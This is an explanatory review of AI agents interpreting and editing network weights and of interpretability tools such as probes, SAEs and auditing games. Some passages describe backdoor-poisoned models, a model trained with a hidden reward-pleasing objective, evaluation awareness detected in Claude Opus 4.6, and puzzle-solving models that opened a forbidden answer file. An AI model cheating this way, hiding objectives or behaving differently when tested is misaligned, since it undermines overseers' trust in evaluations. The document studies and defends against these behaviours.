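All of these agents run the network they are studying. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could often tell what a small network did without running it, given only the weights as text. The model correctly named the game that each of four networks played and the shape that each of three image generators drew. One of the games was Breakout, which it identified from 17,253 numbers with a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

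Takehi and colleagues call this activity weight-space programming, because Astra also wrote and repaired networks without any training. It wrote a network that scored 517 in Breakout, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training. It also edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, raising the model's score on 500 maths problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

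The Qwen result attracted the most attention and is the easiest to misread. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) compares the eight experiments to a magician repeating one trick by different methods, so that each performance seems to rule out the explanation for the previous one. Astra named the games from raw weights, but to study Qwen it wrote Python programs and ran the model.

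Astra's repair addressed Qwen's known tendency to repeat itself until it runs out of space, which happened on 93 per cent of the maths problems. Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when Qwen is looping. Astra found this direction and subtracted it from what two MLP layers add to the stream. It changed 64 output vectors of 1,024 numbers in each layer, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. Qwen could then finish more of its answers. The edit let Qwen use an ability it already had, and Astra could not meaningfully improve a model that rarely loops.

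Others got the same improvement in different ways. Barry showed that choosing the edit is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. A conventional solver needed a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights as Astra, which had taken about eight hours. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7 to between 51 and 58 per cent. Claude changed how strongly the final vector affects the choice of the next token, which makes Qwen's output more random, and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends Qwen's reasoning. It did not change the looping direction. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain.

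An edit that works is weak evidence that the agent understood the fault, because different edits may fix the same fault, just as different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an agent may find a successful edit by searching rather than by understanding the fault. An edit that works only in the conditions where the agent developed it would also suggest shallow understanding. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), agents edited language models to perform six tasks, using sixteen examples of each. The edits usually left the models' general abilities intact, but they did not carry over to differently worded prompts.

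### What the replications found

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026), a three-day study by four researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, confirmed the main results. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else, so it was not copying a network from memory. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

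But most of the information was in the first layer. Each input to these networks represents one kind of object in one square of a 10 × 10 board. During training, the weights for a square change only if the object sometimes appears there, so a simple heatmap of the weights shows a row for the paddle in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man, which a person can recognise too.

Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but incorrectly inferred that the player catches moles by stepping on them. It also identified the layout of the other two games but missed most of their rules. For example, it did not find that a spaceship was firing the objects the player had to dodge.

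The networks Astra writes are much easier to understand than trained ones. Its Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict where it will land. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate the network into Python without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 tested game states.

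Astra seems to plan a program and then express it as weights, and it does poorly when there is no obvious program. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were about 50 per cent accurate. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and ordinary training gives 97 per cent.

The experiment most relevant to inspecting models for hidden faults used small language models that the researchers had poisoned to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra received the weights of a poisoned and a clean model as text and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code. It was right in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison was present throughout training. When the researchers added the poison afterwards, it was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. In another test, Astra compared two sets of changes to a model and picked the malicious one in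 23 of 32 cases. It never found the keyword or described the harmful behaviour.

The perfect score came from ten attempts on the same pair of models, so it is better evidence that Astra's answer was consistent than that the method would work on other pairs. Astra based its answer on a real difference between the two models. Training had changed the vectors for some rare tokens in one model but not in the other. Astra took these tokens to be the keyword, but they probably came from the gibberish.

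Goworek and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their results come from one to five attempts, and that Astra and Claude wrote most of the code, which nobody has independently reviewed.

Kundu's replication was more careful about controls. He trained his own networks, wrote down the grading rules before each experiment and included ten untrained networks, all of which Claude correctly identified as untrained. Claude named three of four Atari games and was correct in 14 of 20 attempts. The Atari networks took the console's memory as input, so Claude had no picture of the board to recognise.

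When Claude couldn't work out what data a network had been trained on, it tended to give the most likely answer. It named English as the training language in all 15 attempts, although the three networks had learned English, Python and Japanese in Roman letters. It also often chose the standard task that matched a network's number of inputs and outputs. In the same 15 attempts, it correctly identified an attention head that copies earlier text. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure it recognises, such as attention circuits and familiar control rules, but resorts to guessing about training data.

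This fits the view of Fazl Barez, who co-authored the survey cited earlier and was not involved in the MIT work. He told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from similar experiments by humans. If so, agents may be good at applying known methods to new networks but worse at noticing when a network needs a new method.

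### Scores on 42 tasks

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested these abilities more systematically, on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Agents could analyse the weights with code but could run the network only a limited number of times, if at all. To stop agents from relying on memory, the benchmark rotates and reorders each network's internals without changing the function it computes.

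A score starts from the improvement G, between 0 and 1, that the agent achieves on the task, and subtracts for side effects and cost:

score = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1r)

Here D is the damage to the network's other abilities, u is the share of the permitted edit that the agent used, and r is the share of its permitted runs. Suppose an agent achieves 0.6 of the possible improvement, lowers other abilities by 0.1, and uses half of the permitted edit and no runs. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.46. Damage to other abilities lowers the score much more than using the permitted edit or runs does.

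The average scores of three of the models were:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a network | 10 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Repair a network | 13 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) | 0.19 |
| Recognise an impossible edit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Write a network | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Compress a network without data | 8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

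Opus scored 0.535 across all 42 tasks. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.568 and Opus 0.546.

Agents did well at reading and writing small networks, but none came close to the best known repair of a language model. Four of the repair tasks involved reasoning loops like the one Astra fixed in Qwen. Opus scored above zero on three of these four, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other models on none.

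The most revealing tasks tested whether an agent could recognize an impossible edit. In some of the language models, a fault hid an ability that a small edit could restore. Others had never learned the relevant facts, so no small edit could supply them. The agent had to tell the two kinds apart and refuse to edit the second. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing. They could often change a network successfully, but couldn't tell from its weights what it had learned.

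The low scores have other possible causes. For half of the 42 tasks, the benchmark's own solution relies on access that the agents lacked, such as training on example prompts, so those tasks may be impossible from the weights alone. Although the benchmark was designed to run without people, it also gives zero to any run that its software flags for a possible breach of the rules until a person reviews it. It flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 13 of DeepSeek's 42, and nobody has reviewed them yet, so the scores are lower bounds.

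### Findings that no person has checked

An agent can validate a finding that no human has checked if a program can test the finding's predictions. The translated Breakout network is the clearest example. Two agents explained the network with a Python program, and a computer compared the two in tens of thousands of situations, where a single different move would have exposed a mistake.

Testing an explanation is harder with language models, because the explanation is in English and has to be turned into predictions, and the agent that proposed it usually also designs the test. Suppose HyVE wrongly concludes that the attention head in the "x" network looks only at the current token and the one before it. Tests on two-token sequences would always support this hypothesis, but a three-token sequence would refute it. HyVE moves on once its own test supports a hypothesis, so a poorly designed test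 can make a wrong explanation look validated.

One remedy is to have a second agent search for inputs on which the explanation fails, and to reward it only for finding them. It is better if the two agents are different models, since copies of one model may overlook the same things. It also helps to choose the test before the agent sees any results, as Kundu did. Neither these measures nor human review can guarantee that an explanation is right. Experts had published the description of the previous-token head, for example, and it turned out to fit only 42 per cent of cases.

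Planted ground truth can measure how often an agent is wrong, which would make it easier to rely on its unchecked findings. On AgenticInterpBench, for instance, the best model mislabelled 21 per cent of parts, and researchers learned this without having to agree on what the parts did. The same approach can compare two agents or show whether a new version is better, and it can reveal false alarms if some of the networks contain nothing unusual.

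As with rarely active neurons, false alarms are a serious problem when faults are rare. In the Turing Institute's tests, Astra was told that one of two candidates was malicious, which an inspector would not know. Suppose an agent judges single models correctly 72 per cent of the time, the same rate as 23 out of 32, whether or not they are malicious. If 1 model in 100 is malicious, the agent will flag about 28 harmless models in every 100 it inspects, and will miss more than a quarter of the malicious ones.

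The error rate also applies only to networks like those in the test. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench average two parts, while the published circuit for objects in boxes has 64. More importantly, a planted circuit has a short explanation that people can understand, because a person wrote it. A benchmark of such circuits can show whether agents find such explanations when they exist, but not whether trained networks have them. If part of a language model's computation depended on concepts that people can't understand, tests on planted circuits wouldn't show what an agent would report about it.

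Researchers can make planted networks more realistic, as auditing games do by hiding a fault in an ordinary language model. They can also measure how closely a planted network resembles a trained one. By this measure, some of the most striking results in this area transfer poorly to trained networks. In the Breakout network that agents translated perfectly, only 4 per cent of the weights are nonzero, and their typical size is 10. In a network trained to play the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and their typical size is 0.08.

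## Practical tasks, compared with simpler methods

Researchers can also judge an interpretability method by using it on a practical task. They choose a task with a right answer, such as recognising harmful requests, and compare the method with the simplest alternative they can find. A program can then score both methods on the same examples. This also builds the kind of track record that Hendrycks and Hiscott want funding to depend on.

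### Linear probes

The usual cheap alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless examples, runs them through the model and records an activation vector h for each. The probe then estimates the probability that a request is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Training chooses the direction w and the constant b that best fit the labels. Suppose h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. Then w · h + b = 1, and the probe gives a probability of 0.73. In a real model h has thousands of entries, but the probe needs only one weight for each, so it takes almost no compute to train or run.

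Probing works on any network whose activations are available, and software can do all of it once someone supplies labelled examples. In that sense, probes are already general and automated. But a probe detects a concept without explaining how the network computes or uses it. Sharkey and colleagues also caution that probes find correlations, not necessarily the variables that cause a network's behaviour.

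Researchers often evaluate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results with SAEs. Their team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, SAEs should already make something new possible.

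The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Another 3,850 examples from different collections tested whether a detector still worked on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also put harmful-sounding text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. The jailbreaks and instructions in the test set differed from those in the training set, so a detector that had only learned the wording of the training ones would fail.

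They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar examples. A linear probe can use every coordinate of h, so it has many chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE entries has fewer, and if those entries match the concepts the model uses, the probe should generalize better.

Instead, the linear probe did better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries fit the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

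Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h, its AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A drop of 0.048 from an AUROC of 0.999 raises the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. So the SAE had discarded information that mattered much more on unfamiliar data than on the training data.

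SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. While looking for the entries that best separated the two classes, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery.

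The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. The decision also drew on other groups' poor results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and on Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks on which they beat simpler methods should not be so hard.

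### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

Smith and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the result. The SAEs may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts, as happens in feature absorption. They may also have represented accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few entries would not make it more likely to use the meaningful ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, and then even a perfect SAE would not help much.

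Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, pressed the last point in an exchange with Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe on a few of its entries might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of concepts, rather than testing the SAEs themselves. Nanda replied that he would have been happy if the SAE probes had come close to matching ordinary ones. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs lacked the right concepts, whatever the reason.

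Marks seems right that the test could not show whether the SAE had found the model's own concepts. The linear probe learns from labels that define "harmful" as the benchmark does, while the SAE never sees those labels. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's, an SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would lose points. Another participant in the discussion suggested the fairer test of predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, for which the model's own concept is the right one.

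But this defence doesn't make SAEs any more useful for filtering requests. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds. On his view, a win for probes is evidence that interpretability in general, not just SAEs, is less necessary than people thought.

### More datasets and a test of steering

One task could be unusually bad for SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary linear probes on a wide range of datasets, including under difficult conditions such as few examples or many wrong labels. Averaged over the datasets, SAE probes did worse under every condition. They sometimes did better on individual datasets, mostly simple ones for which the SAE had a single highly relevant entry.

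A practitioner could use both kinds of probe and rely on whichever suits the data, so Kantamneni and colleagues also built combinations of methods. Combinations that included SAE probes did not consistently beat those made only of ordinary methods, which suggests that SAEs added little that the other methods had missed.

SAEs did reveal problems with the data. One entry was about as accurate as a dataset's official labels at predicting whether a sentence was grammatical, because so many of those labels were wrong. But simpler methods gave similar insights. For example, a researcher can look at the texts on which a linear probe is most active and notice that they share some irrelevant feature. The same researchers' *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear whether the field is making progress. It still considers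 work on more ambitious versions of SAEs reasonable.

A team at Anthropic reported that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Its detector used each entry's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach could beat probes that use a single token. It did not consistently beat probes that use attention to combine information from many tokens, so whether SAEs have an advantage can depend on the baseline.

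Steering is a different kind of task. The aim is to change what a model writes, often by adding a multiple of some direction v to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

If the steering strength α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of steering and concept detection on a common benchmark. One simple method sets v to the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't. Another is to prompt the model to include the concept. Prompting was best at steering, the difference between averages was among the best at detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either.

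Later work partly revised the conclusion about steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAEs could come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on the same benchmark. The difference was that they used supervision to choose and label the entries. A description based on the texts that activate an entry may not match what the entry does when strengthened, as with the neuron that adds "John", but the entries they chose mostly had the effects that their labels suggested.

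So some of the poor performance came from picking the wrong entries. But supervision requires labelled examples, and part of the appeal of SAEs was the hope of avoiding them. Better selection also doesn't help when the needed entry is missing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but this result and the disagreement between seeds both suggest that a needed entry will often be missing.

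### Neurons as detectors and controls

If SAEs are unreliable, researchers could go back to neurons, which need no extra training. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety-related tasks. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and what they contribute to the output.

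The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a company that has such examples. For a new kind of harm with no examples yet, the relevant comparison is with the two kinds of search, which the neurons usually outperformed.

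Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This is a better result than SAEs had on AxBench, since the neurons are already in the model and need no separate training. But prompting did so well on AxBench that a developer would also want to know whether a plain instruction achieves the same thing.

Shone and Dunlap's most informative experiment concerned unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance, as if unlearning had removed the knowledge.

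The researchers then compared the output probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers, a step that needed no interpretability method. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Examining neurons helped explain how the knowledge had become hidden. After unlearning with the methods that did best on the standard test, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before, but stayed weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the answer. In some of these models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With other unlearning methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end.

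Here the explanation supported a correct prediction of what would repair the model, and random neurons served as a control. The result could also matter in practice, because anyone with access to the weights might reverse such a change. Infobae notes that the study did not test whether the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack. Shone and Dunlap suggest that developers keep dangerous knowledge separate, beginning when training starts. Anthropic also lists work on confining such knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters, so that developers can remove it afterwards.

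### Searching for a hidden objective

Detection and steering start from a concept someone has already named. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden fault, and others try to find it without knowing what to look for.

Marks and co-workers ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, even when doing so was a mistake. A reward model is a program that grades another model's answers during training. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Of the four teams that investigated it, three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

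The successful teams used SAEs among other techniques, but the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the teams could also search the training data. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline in this game. He took this mainly as evidence that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. Anthropic has since released an open replication of the model, so other groups can compare methods on it.

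*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tested whether language-model agents could investigate a deliberately misaligned model from beginning to end. Agents with access to natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back, did better than agents with other tools. They could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data, which is a harder test because a semantic search would have nothing to look through.

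This is some of the best evidence that tools for reading activations can beat alternatives at a task people care about. It also depends little on human judgement, since agents did the investigating and the researchers knew the right answer. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The behaviours they studied included backdoors, which appear only when a particular trigger is present.

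However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave strong traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, and these traces can reveal the subject. A fault that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might not leave such clear traces. Shone and Dunlap's comparison also requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

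### Internal evidence in a developer's own decisions

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoders helped to diagnose behaviour relevant to safety. They also revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although its answer did not mention this.

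Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model recognised that it was being tested, and reading its answers would not reveal this. As with activation oracles, the description might reflect only what any reader could guess from the prompt, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques.

The evidence therefore affected how much the auditors could rely on behavioural tests. This is a more modest role than deciding whether to release a model, and the case studies can't show whether Anthropic would have decided differently without this evidence. That would be easier to judge if a developer said in advance which internal findings would delay a release.

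Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses simple probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. In November 2026 Goodfire described using probes during training as well. In one experiment, models had to solve maths puzzles and received a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise this cheating and says this sharply reduced it.

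So far Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest ones. Training against a probe also risks teaching a model to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect, so that the probe's readings improve while the behaviour stays the same. Researchers can check for this by measuring the cheating directly, for example by recording whether a model opens the file.

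### Useful tools that explain little

A linear probe that scores 0.999 can be very useful without showing how a model recognises harm. An explanation can also be detailed without helping anyone do the task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained in detail how a network adds numbers modulo 113, but researchers would reject that explanation if they judged it by whether it beat a simpler method, such as a calculator, at addition.

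A true explanation is most likely to have an advantage where labelled examples aren't enough. Marks gives the example of a model that might report either what is true or what its user believes. The two answers are the same on every question the user can check, so researchers can't tell from those questions which of the two a probe trained on them has learned to detect. If they understood the mechanisms behind the answers, they might be able to distinguish the two without new examples.

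He and his colleagues had tried a simple version of this. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession and gender were correlated. They then removed the SAE entries related to gender, without using any examples that went against this correlation. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still believes that interpretability could solve harder problems of this kind.

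Another participant doubted that such problems would be common in practice, because people might be able to create the missing examples if they put as much effort into that as they put into interpretability. A convincing case for Marks's view would be a task where researchers seriously tried to collect better data, failed, and then succeeded by using an explanation.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

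These results contributed to a wider disagreement about what interpretability research should aim for. At the end of 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones. In their view, researchers don't need to reverse engineer the network if prompting or a probe solves the problem.

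Smith and colleagues had already doubted that a network has a single set of true concepts for an SAE to recover, but they thought an approximate understanding might be enough to debug a model or detect deception. Marks similarly thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of understanding networks fully. A method chosen because it does well on today's tasks may fail when models change, whereas understanding how a network works could also help with unforeseen problems. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's demand for nearly complete explanations is another reason to pursue this goal, at least for anyone who wants to rule out a hidden objective in a network.

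Gao's group offers weight-sparse transformers as evidence that this ambition is realistic. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. The group instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Unlike training an SAE, this method produces a different network, which should be easier to interpret.

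The researchers found the circuit for each task by removing every part of the model that the task did not need. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the circuits were more than ten times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that performed equally well.

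These circuits, like others made of neurons, avoid the problems of a learned dictionary. A program can also measure progress by the size of the circuit needed for a given level of performance. But the tasks are very simple, and people designed them and worked out what the circuits' parts do.

Weight-sparse transformers also take much more compute to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability, so developers are unlikely to use them for their best models. Gao's group has explored training them to match parts of an existing ordinary model, which would make the approach more relevant to models already in use. The accuracy of the explanation would then depend on how closely the sparse model matched the original, as it does with SAEs and transcoders.
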